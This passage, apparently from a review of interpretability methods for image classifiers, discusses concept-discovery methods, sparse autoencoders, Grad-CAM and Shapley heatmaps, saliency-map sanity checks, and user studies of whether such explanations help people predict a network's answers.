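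The most important concept ACE found for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48. They also pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network named the right class in more than 80% of these collages, so the concepts were often sufficient for the prediction without a whole object. This is good evidence that the network uses the concepts ACE finds. But ACE finds only things that can be cut out of a picture and that recur across a class, so it misses the faint patterns Ilyas and colleagues studied.

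ACE also puts each segment into only one group, even if it shows both grass and fur. CRAFT, a method from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allows mixtures. It takes random crops from pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and records the average activation of each channel. It then looks for a short list of concept vectors from which it can rebuild every crop's activations by addition:

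$$A\approx UW^{\mathsf T},\qquad U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0$$

Each row of A holds the activations for one crop, each column of W is a concept vector, and U records how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, if the concept vectors are (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), a crop with activations (3, 3, 4) contains one unit of the first concept and two of the second, and the second channel is part of both. Because none of these numbers can be negative, concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce vectors that correspond to parts of things. If a concept is still unclear, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the process at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the concept's components.

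Fel and colleagues warn that the concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones the network uses. They therefore repeatedly multiply each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1 and measure how much the class score varies. A concept's importance is the share of that variation that would remain if all the other concepts stayed fixed. If the score were 4 times the first random number plus 3 times the second, the shares would be 16/25 = 0.64 and 9/25 = 0.36. Removing concepts in order of this importance lowered the network's score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

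A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". Fel and colleagues used CRAFT to trace the mistake to two concepts, which they call "dirt" and "ski pants". The second is linked to shovels because people often wear ski pants when clearing snow.

They also tested whether the concepts helped people predict a network's answers on new pictures. The table gives average accuracy over three sessions.

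| Task | No explanation | With CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (a biased network) | 62% | 94% |
| Leaves that are hard for non-experts to classify | 75% | 86% |
| Red fox or kit fox | 60% | 52% |

The first result is impressive; by comparison, ACE's concepts raised accuracy only to 71% on the same task. But no method in the comparison, including CRAFT, helped with the foxes, where the network's failures were complex. Concepts seem most useful when the network relies on one thing that is easy to describe once someone has noticed it.

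### Following one prediction through chosen channels

ACE and CRAFT's importance scores describe a whole class. An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, explains a single prediction by tracing the class score backwards. It divides the score among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels, producing one heatmap of the regions that contributed most. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, modified the procedure so that only the share passing through a chosen channel continues downwards.

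Suppose a "dog" score of 10 consists of 6 from a fur channel, 3 from an eye channel and 1 from all the rest. Setting every channel except fur to zero and tracing the 6 back to the picture produces a map for fur alone. Repeating this for the eye channel produces a second map. The fur channel contributed twice as much to the score as the eye channel.

When the network classified a picture as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, especially the eye and a red stripe. It didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, or how important the head was compared with the feathers. The separate maps pointed to channels for a red spot, black eyes, and dots on the body, and the dots contributed most. Achtibat and colleagues chose these names themselves after looking at example pictures.

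They also changed how those examples are selected. The usual examples are the pictures that activate a channel most, but a channel can activate strongly without mattering for the prediction. They instead pick the pictures in which the channel contributes most to a given class. The examples can then differ between classes, which is useful for polysemantic channels. The examples for ResNet-50's channel 1660 should be clocks when the prediction is "digital clock" and cauliflowers when it is "cauliflower". The channel would still have two meanings, but an explanation of one prediction needs only one of them.

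### A longer dictionary

CRAFT learns a short list of concepts for one class. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for all pictures at once, usually with many more entries than the layer has channels. If e is the list of a layer's activations at one place in a picture, the encoder computes

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{enc}(e-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\big)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activations from the result:

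$$\hat e=W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}$$

Here z has one number per dictionary entry, the b terms are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that belongs to one entry. In the standard version, training minimises the error plus a penalty on the size of the entries:

$$\|e-\hat e\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The penalty pushes most entries to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer of them active but makes the reconstruction less exact.

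The code that stored six features in four channels shows how this can work. The formula for reading fur, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), is one row of an encoder, with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and a constant of −1. The decoder's six columns are the rows of the feature table. A picture with only fur has activations (1, 1, 0, 0). The encoder turns on only the fur entry, and the decoder returns (1, 1, 0, 0). A picture with both fur and flame still turns on all six entries, so the decoder returns (3, 3, 3, 3) instead of (1, 1, 1, 1). Like superposition, the method depends on few features being present at once.

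Sparse autoencoders are based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a layer's activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, with few active at a time, and that each direction matches a concept people can understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that training encourages only the mathematical parts of the hypothesis. A dictionary of directions could be large, sparse and nearly perpendicular even if none of its entries meant anything to a person.

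Most sparse autoencoder work on images uses transformers, but Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to five early layers of a CNN. Earlier researchers had found single channels in this network that respond to curves at particular angles, but some angles had no channel. The autoencoder found curve features for several of the missing angles. It also split a channel that responded to curves at two very different angles into one feature for each angle and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the sparsity penalty, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third came from a flaw in the autoencoder and is not something the network represents.

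InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. When Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on a whole layer, no feature lay entirely in the branch with the 5×5 filters, and even the most concentrated had only about 80% of its weight there. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within a branch and had at first trained on one branch at a time. The result is some of the most direct evidence that a CNN spreads recognisable features over many channels, but it comes from selected examples, and Gorton calls it a very early report. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), still lists automated interpretation of the features as future work.

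Some concepts may not be single directions. The angle of a curve varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn, so a network might represent it as a loop, with each angle at a different point. An autoencoder would split such a loop into several entries, each covering a range of angles. The new curve detectors could be such entries, and their number would then depend partly on the size of the dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 for studying whole shapes in the space of activations, which they call concept manifolds, instead of individual directions.

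### Good reconstruction, poor descriptions

Chiaburu and colleagues tested how well words can describe the entries in such dictionaries. They trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three image encoders, all transformers, and three collections of pictures, which makes 27 combinations. They then adapted an automatic test from research on language models:

1. Cut each picture into a 4×4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
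2. Give a language model the captions from five pictures that strongly activate a dictionary entry, along with the entry's activation in each square, and ask it what the entry responds to.
3. Give a language model that description and the captions from ten other pictures, five that strongly activate the entry and five chosen at random. Ask it to predict the activation in each square.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

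This correlation is the *autointerpretability score*. It is a stricter test than finding a theme in a few striking pictures, because the description must also predict where the entry responds weakly or not at all. The table compares this score with R², the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Type of autoencoder | Active entries, out of 12,288 | R² | Mean autointerpretability score |
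|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 6,100 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK (keeps a fixed share of the largest entries) | about 2,400 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit (picks entries one at a time) | about 100 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

The high R² values are less remarkable than they look. The encoders describe each image patch with 384 or 768 numbers, and the first two types of autoencoder used several times that many active entries to reproduce them. These autoencoders were hardly sparse, so their low scores are weak evidence of what a properly sparse dictionary could achieve. The matching pursuit autoencoders are a fairer test. Their descriptions scored higher, but even the best mean correlation, 0.43, leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained.

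Other measures of quality didn't agree with this score or, mostly, with one another. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations ran in the opposite direction from what the linear representation hypothesis would suggest. One measure, the monosemanticity score, is based on how similar the pictures that activate an entry are to one another. On the final layer of one encoder, the autoencoder's entries did better than the encoder's own units on autointerpretability (0.35 against 0.28) but worse on monosemanticity (0.05 against 0.06). A researcher could therefore conclude that the autoencoder made the network easier or harder to understand, depending on the measure.

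To test whether the automatic score reflects human understanding, Chiaburu and colleagues gave 16 valid participants the same task for two entries, one for branches and one for water. On the 14 usable pictures, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so the true agreement could be anywhere from slight to very strong. Both entries were easy to name, so the study did not test obscure ones.

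Low scores may partly reflect the captions, since the language model has no access to details the captioning model leaves out. Participants in Colin and colleagues' study looked at the pictures themselves and could point to where many sparse autoencoder features would appear. People may therefore recognise a feature that the captioning and language models together fail to describe.

The dictionary may not always need to be longer than the list of channels either. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original number of dimensions and only rotates the space so that a few coordinates hold most of the information about each picture. The paper studies models that connect pictures and text, not ordinary CNN classifiers. Participants preferred the resulting concepts to those from a recent sparse autoencoder, but they judged how well the words described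 the picture, and a word can do that well without describing what the model computes.

### Labels written by a program

Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection could use only the concepts that people had already marked in its pictures. Chiaburu and colleagues describe two later methods that need no such markings. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on pictures and text to compare a unit's activations with a list of words that the user supplies. It can choose only the best word on the list, even if none is right. MILAN writes a free description, choosing the one that is most strongly associated with the regions where the unit is active:

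$$\log p(\text{description}\mid\text{regions})-\log p(\text{description})$$

Subtracting the second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any picture, such as "an object". The evaluation compared the descriptions with ones that people had written. This shows whether a person looking at the same regions would agree with a description, but not whether the description holds for other pictures.

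Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, tested their labels for hidden units on new pictures. They trained a ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene and studied the 64 units of a layer near its output. For each unit, they collected the pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in every picture. A program then performed *concept induction*, searching a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia for a class or combination of classes that covered the objects in the first set but not those in the second.

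The labels' *coverage*, the share of these pictures that a label sorts correctly, was above 0.96 for every active unit. Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network.

| Label | Coverage | Pictures of the label that activate the unit | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
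| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| Central reservation (the strip dividing a road) | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| Plank and casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

The last two labels have the highest coverage in the table but are worthless. With two million classes to choose from, some combination will fit almost any set of pictures by chance. Coverage can also be high just because one group of pictures is much larger than the other. If a unit responds strongly to 5 pictures and hardly at all to 1,000, a label that applies to none of the 1,005 sorts 99.5% of them correctly.

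Dalal and colleagues accepted a label if at least 80% of the new pictures for that label activated the unit, and 20 labels passed. This rule ignores the last column of the table. If 5% of all photographs show a central reservation, the table's figures imply that a response from that unit raises the chance that a photograph shows one from 5% to only 5.6%. For a crosswalk, the same calculation gives 14%. In a further test on another set of new pictures, 19 of the 20 units responded significantly more strongly to the labelled thing, but a statistically significant difference can still be far too small for a user to rely on.

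The criterion for activating a unit is also unclear. The stated threshold is 80% of the unit's maximum, which is 8.72 for the crosswalk unit. Reportedly, 91% of the fresh crosswalk pictures passed it, but that can't be right if their median response was 4.13. The pattern across the other units suggests the percentages count any response above zero. If so, the labels were based on very strong responses, while the test also counted very weak ones.

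Zimmermann and colleagues had already found that people who learned what a unit responds to from its most extreme pictures did much worse on less extreme ones. A label that describes only the top pictures likewise leaves out most of what a unit does. A simple safeguard is to sample from the whole range of activation, as Gorton did by drawing examples from ten levels. This may produce a vaguer label or none, but that result is more useful than a precise label that holds for only a handful of pictures.

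### Recognisable concepts and the ones that count

A label can be accurate across a unit's whole range and still explain nothing about the prediction, because the network may barely use that unit. Dalal and colleagues tested whether crosswalks activate a unit, but not whether the unit affects the answer "street". Establishing that requires a calculation or experiment that links the concept to the output.

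In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) try to provide both a name and such a link. The language model GPT-4o lists visible attributes for each class, such as red shoulder patches for the red-winged blackbird, and a segmentation program looks for them in the pictures. For each attribute that the program finds often enough, ConEx averages the activations of 100 segments showing it and subtracts the average for 100 segments showing other concepts. The result is a concept vector, which ConEx uses to locate the concept in a new picture. It then combines the location with relevance propagation and measures how far the predicted probability falls when it blacks out the concept.

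In the user study, 58 people saw pictures from five ImageNet classes with one concept highlighted. They looked for the matching concept among five candidates, each shown as a set of example images, and could choose up to three or none. They also said which candidates they recognised and described those in a word or two. The network was a ResNet-50, and the methods compared included ACE and MCD, which both find concepts without labels.

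| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Concepts that participants recognised | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant. Its design partly explains this, because its concepts begin as phrases that a language model gives as typical of the class, while ACE and MCD take theirs from the activations. Participants still didn't recognise about three in ten of ConEx's concepts. Unlike those in Fel and colleagues' study, they also never had to predict the network's output, so the study shows that people understood the concepts but not whether they understood the network.

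Elisha and colleagues tested the link to the prediction separately, using FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts can be removed one by one. Removing a part shows how much it matters to the network. ConEx scored 0.64 for correctness, the highest of the six methods compared. The scale runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no relation, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between the importance ConEx gives a part and the effect of removing it. The parts served as ready-made concepts, so even the best method ranked the concepts' importance poorly when they were already correctly named.

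ConEx also discards attributes that don't overlap enough with the object. Elisha and colleagues suggest that relying on concepts that do overlap helps to keep background artefacts out of explanations. But if the network uses the background, a faithful explanation has to include it. For example, a network might predict pneumonia from the mark that a hospital stamps in the corner of its X-rays. GPT-4o would be unlikely to list that mark as a sign of pneumonia, and if it did, this filter would probably remove it.

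## Heatmaps: how they are made and what people learn from them

A heatmap colours the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction. It doesn't name any concepts, so viewers have to work out what in those regions matters. Heatmaps are the most common kind of explanation for image classifiers, partly because they work with almost any trained CNN and require no labelled concepts or retraining.

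### Grad-CAM on a 2×2 grid

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the network's last convolutional layer. Its channels tend to respond to parts of objects, and they still record where in the picture each response occurs. The method first calculates the gradient, which is how fast the class score s would rise if channel c responded a little more strongly at position (i, j). Averaging this over all Z positions gives the channel a single weight:

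$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{c,ij}}$$

Here $A_c$ is the channel's grid of responses. The map is the weighted sum of all the channels, with negative values replaced by zero:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c A_c\Big)$$

Take a layer with two channels on a 2×2 grid. The first has a weight of 1 and a response of 2 at the top left. The second has a weight of −0.5 and a response of 3 at the bottom right. Then

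$$1\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the top left survives. Stretched to the size of the picture, the map highlights the top-left quarter and nothing else.

The heatmap shows the viewer where the supporting evidence is but not what it is. It would look the same whether the first channel responded to fur, to wheels, or to both clocks and cauliflowers. Achtibat and colleagues recover some of the missing information by tracing relevance through one channel at a time.

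The map also omits the evidence against the class. If the score depends linearly on these responses, the two channels together contribute 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the bottom-right corner cancels three quarters of the support. If the second channel's response rose from 3 to 10, the total would fall to −3, but the heatmap would not change.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they expect those regions to belong to other objects, and the resulting map locates the named object better. This is reasonable for finding a cat in a picture, but less so for explaining why the network almost answered "dog". They also propose a second map, made by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −1 and 0.5, and only the bottom right has a positive value, 1.5.

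How closely a Grad-CAM map matches the network's computation depends on what comes after the last convolutional layer. If the network averages each channel and takes a weighted sum, Grad-CAM's weights are proportional to the network's own. The map before ReLU is then an exact breakdown of the score by position, apart from the bias and a constant factor. VGG-16 has several more layers between the last convolutional layer and the score, so the gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

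The map is also coarse. For VGG-16 it has 14 × 14 cells, enough to locate a cat but not to show whether its stripes or its ears matter. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also propose *Guided Grad-CAM*, which multiplies the map by the output of an older method, *guided backpropagation*. That method traces the gradient back to the pixels and sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. The combined image is sharp enough to show the stripes and ears.

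Sometimes the location a heatmap highlights is enough to lead researchers to a problem. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search, and it classified only 82% of its test pictures correctly. The maps highlighted faces and hair, but the researchers had to think of gender themselves and check the data. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test.

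### Hiding parts of the picture

LIME and SHAP need only the network's scores for altered pictures, not its channels or gradients. LIME divides a picture into *superpixels*, patches of similar colour, and hides random selections of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the class score from which patches are visible, and takes each patch's coefficient as its importance. SHAP uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A region's value is the average change in the score when it is revealed, taken over every order in which the regions could be revealed. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.6 with only the head visible, 0.3 with only the grass, and 0.9 with both. The head adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and 0.6 if second, so its value is 0.55. The grass adds 0.2 or 0.3, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up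 to the whole rise of 0.8. Fifty regions have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample. Both methods can give a region a negative value, but neither shows which property of the region matters.

### Does the map depend on the network?

An edge detector uses no information about the network, yet it would trace the same outline of a bird as a convincing-looking heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested whether heatmaps change when the network does.

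"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. The first test replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down until nothing the network had learned was left, and compared the map at each stage with the original. The second test shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. The tests used Inception v3, a large CNN trained on ImageNet, and small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes.

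| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how a small change in each pixel would change the score | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the weighted channels of the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient while the picture fades in from black, then multiplies by the pixel's value | Mixed |
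| Guided backpropagation | Traces the gradient back, removing negative values at each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |

Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmap however many layers were random. With the two mixed methods, the bird was still recognisable after many layers had been randomised, although the signs of the values were unrelated to the original signs. Multiplying by the input picture explains much of this. The background of a handwritten digit is black, with a value of zero, so the product there is zero whatever the network computes. The digit therefore stands out even when the gradient is pure noise.

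### Objections to the randomisation tests

Whether integrated gradients passes the randomization check depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the heatmap values. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the method passes when the signs are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the method's maps had almost no correlation with the originals once the last layer was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues had seen the same drop when they kept the signs. A viewer benefits from this only if the heatmap shows the signs, for example in red and blue.

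The test pictures may also have been too simple. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained and a random network could both highlight it, and both maps would be right. They built pictures from two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. After training, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and ignored the baboon, while its maps for an untrained network highlighted both. So the method depends on the network to some extent. However, Selvaraju and colleagues had found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in one picture were almost identical. Both results make sense if guided backpropagation shows what a network responds to but not which class the response supports.

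Binder and colleagues object to the scoring. One common measure of similarity between two maps contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different, which the test rewards. A method can thus improve its score by being noisy, and plain gradients are noisy.

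Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the map should still mark it as unimportant. In a ResNet, shortcuts carry signals past each layer. When the team randomised a single layer, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. In tests that hide parts of the picture, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient methods that had beaten them in the randomisation test. Some of the team helped to invent relevance propagation, so they have an interest in the outcome, but readers can check the argument about noise on paper.

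Researchers still use the test, for instance on a transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The test often fails to distinguish between methods. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed when the researchers randomised all the weights of a simple network. If a map stays the same after the weights are randomised, a user can't learn anything from it about what the network learned, even if it highlights the right region. But a larger change in the map does not make one method better than another.

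### Predicting a network from its heatmaps

The first human tests of Grad-CAM asked people to identify what maps showed and to compare networks, but not to predict anything. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps for pictures containing two kinds of object and asked which object each map was for. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. Another 54 workers compared maps from a stronger and a weaker network that had given the same correct answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the stronger network more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

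Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured simulatability instead. They adapted a VGG-16 to PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and asked 64 people with a technical background whether it would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each new picture, participants could study 12 similar examples: six in which the network had found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported one that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, for the examples but not for the new picture.

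Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Over 14 pictures, the difference is less than one extra correct prediction per person. Participants with heatmaps were no more confident than those without. Seeing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference.

Participants found the network's mistakes hardest to predict. Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% when the network was right, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there (a false alarm) and 36.7% when it missed one. People expected the network to be right on about two thirds of the pictures, but it was right on only six of the 14. With heatmaps, accuracy was 49.2% on false alarms and 43.8% on misses. The averages imply that it was about 45% and 30% without them, and that heatmaps made almost no difference on pictures the network got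 right. The small benefit of heatmaps therefore seems to have come from the network's mistakes, but there were only four false alarms and four misses, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that they did not design the study for this comparison.

The heatmaps changed what people paid attention to. Of the features that participants with heatmaps thought the network used, 84% were things a heatmap could mark, such as legs or a tail, compared with 55% in the group without heatmaps. Participants with heatmaps also mentioned background and colour less often. This may have hurt their predictions if the network was sensitive to contrast or lighting, which affect the whole picture and have no location to highlight. Heatmaps also explain misses poorly, because they can't mark something the network failed to find, and they were almost blank for missed animals.

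### When heatmaps help and when they don't

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study with 1,150 participants, of whom about 240 per task passed the quality checks. Each participant saw only one kind of heatmap or none. In each of three sessions they studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps. A control group saw maps of what generally catches the eye in a picture, which did not depend on the network.

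In the first task, a CNN distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its answers were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes, again with half of its answers wrong. The table gives the average accuracy over the three sessions, compared with 50% for guessing.

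| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Control map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient × input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad (averages the gradient over noisy copies) | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

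Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. A coarse patch of colour is enough to show that a network relies on snow, but showing that it relies on the veins and edges of a leaf may require finer detail.

Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the important regions of the two foxes look alike. A heatmap can highlight an ear without showing whether it matters that the ear is pointed, narrow or large. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked in each task, and heatmaps helped less when the regions were more similar. But there were only three tasks, and many other differences between the fox task and the other two could explain the pattern. CRAFT, which also shows examples of what the network responds to, didn't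 help with the foxes either, so the lack of this information in heatmaps may be only part of the problem.

### Changing the colours and the shapes

People might learn more from heatmaps if they were easier to read. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *See What I Mean?* as part of their CUE model (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), which divides understanding into perceiving, comprehending and interpreting an explanation. They showed 455 online workers 16 pictures each, with heatmaps from relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or LIME in three colour schemes, including Cividis, which was designed for people with colour-deficient vision. Participants judged whether the network's prediction was correct.

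Participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, and no colour scheme made a significant difference. Their average confidence was 73%. They apparently accepted about 70% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones, so even with the heatmaps they could barely tell the two apart. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the heatmaps helped or hurt.

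The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, were about as accurate as the others but were less confident and found the task harder. Cividis did not close this gap and may have widened it. Labarta and colleagues take the results as support for their model because legibility affected how people experienced the task. But legibility didn't affect whether people judged the network correctly, which is the measure closest to understanding.

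*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) changes the highlighted regions instead. Superpixels can cut an object in two or merge it with its surroundings. The method finds connected areas that are lighter or darker than a given level, fills any holes in them and repeats this at many levels, which produces shapes nested inside larger shapes. It calculates a Shapley value for each shape and labels it by size and geometry, for example "circle" or "elongated". Users can then learn that a large elongated structure supported the prediction. This adds a little of the missing information about what is in the region, though a limb and a lamp post would get the same label.

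The user study had 43 participants. In one task they saw a heatmap and a picture with everything hidden except the most important region, and chose the object's name from four options or "not sure". They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other Shapley methods. They then compared the heatmaps side by side, and preferred MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. MorphoSHAP also had the shortest median response time, but the differences were not statistically significant.

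Participants did not have to predict the network's answer in either task. Naming a visible object tests whether the region is recognisable, and a faithful heatmap scores poorly on this test when the network relies on the background. If a network recognised wolves by snow, a faithful heatmap would show a patch of snow, and few participants would answer "wolf". Participants also judged only heatmaps, so the study did not test the shape labels, the most original part of the method.

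### Why faithfulness scores don't settle the matter

Developers usually evaluate heatmaps without human participants. The *deletion* test removes pixels from the image, most important first, and tracks how quickly the class score falls. The *insertion* test starts with an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. If the heatmap is faithful, the class score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

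These scores depend on choices unrelated to the map, such as what replaces the deleted pixels. A photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the network's training data. Prabhakaran and colleagues averaged scores over two CNNs and a vision transformer. MorphoSHAP's insertion score, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.875 when hidden regions were grey and 0.786 when they were black. On ImageNet, integrated gradients had the second-best deletion score of the 11 methods compared but the worst insertion score, so a developer could call it one of the most faithful methods or the least faithful, depending on the test.

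Even a perfect score would only measure the relation between the heatmap and the network. A heatmap can mark the right pixels in one picture without giving the viewer a rule that applies to the next one. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that a viewer who sees a highlighted nose can't tell how far the network's score would fall without it, or whether the network needs the nose and ears together.

Colin and colleagues compared deletion scores with how much each method had helped people. They found no positive relation, and some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful on the husky and leaf tasks. They suspect that faithfulness may even come at the expense of usefulness. Six methods and two tasks are too few to establish that, but the results do show that a good deletion score can't replace testing a heatmap on people.

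## Explaining by examples, prototypes and sentences

Viewers of a heatmap have to work out what matters in the highlighted region. One way to help them is to show other pictures that produce similar activations in the network, in the hope that they will see what the pictures have in common. Another is to have a language model write out the reason.

### The nearest training pictures

To explain why a CNN labelled a picture "lemon", a program can search the training set for the most similar pictures and show them with their labels. "Similar" means that the activations in some chosen layer are close, so the choice of layer matters. Distances between raw pixels would mostly reflect brightness and position, while distances between class scores would mostly find pictures that got the same answer. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness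 and human-AI team accuracy*, used the last layer of ResNet-50 before the class scores, which describes each picture with 2,048 channel averages. The distance between pictures Q and G is

$$D(Q,G)=1-\frac{f(Q)\cdot f(G)}{\|f(Q)\|\,\|f(G)\|}$$

where f(Q) is the list of averages for Q. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

Pictures can be close by this measure for reasons that would not occur to a person. One photograph showed an ibex, a wild goat, against clouds in a blue sky, and the nearest training pictures were mostly of parachutes. An invented example with only three channels shows how this can happen:

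| Picture | Sky | Cloud | Horns | Cosine with the new picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New picture: ibex against the sky | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Parachute | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Ibex on a rock | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 |

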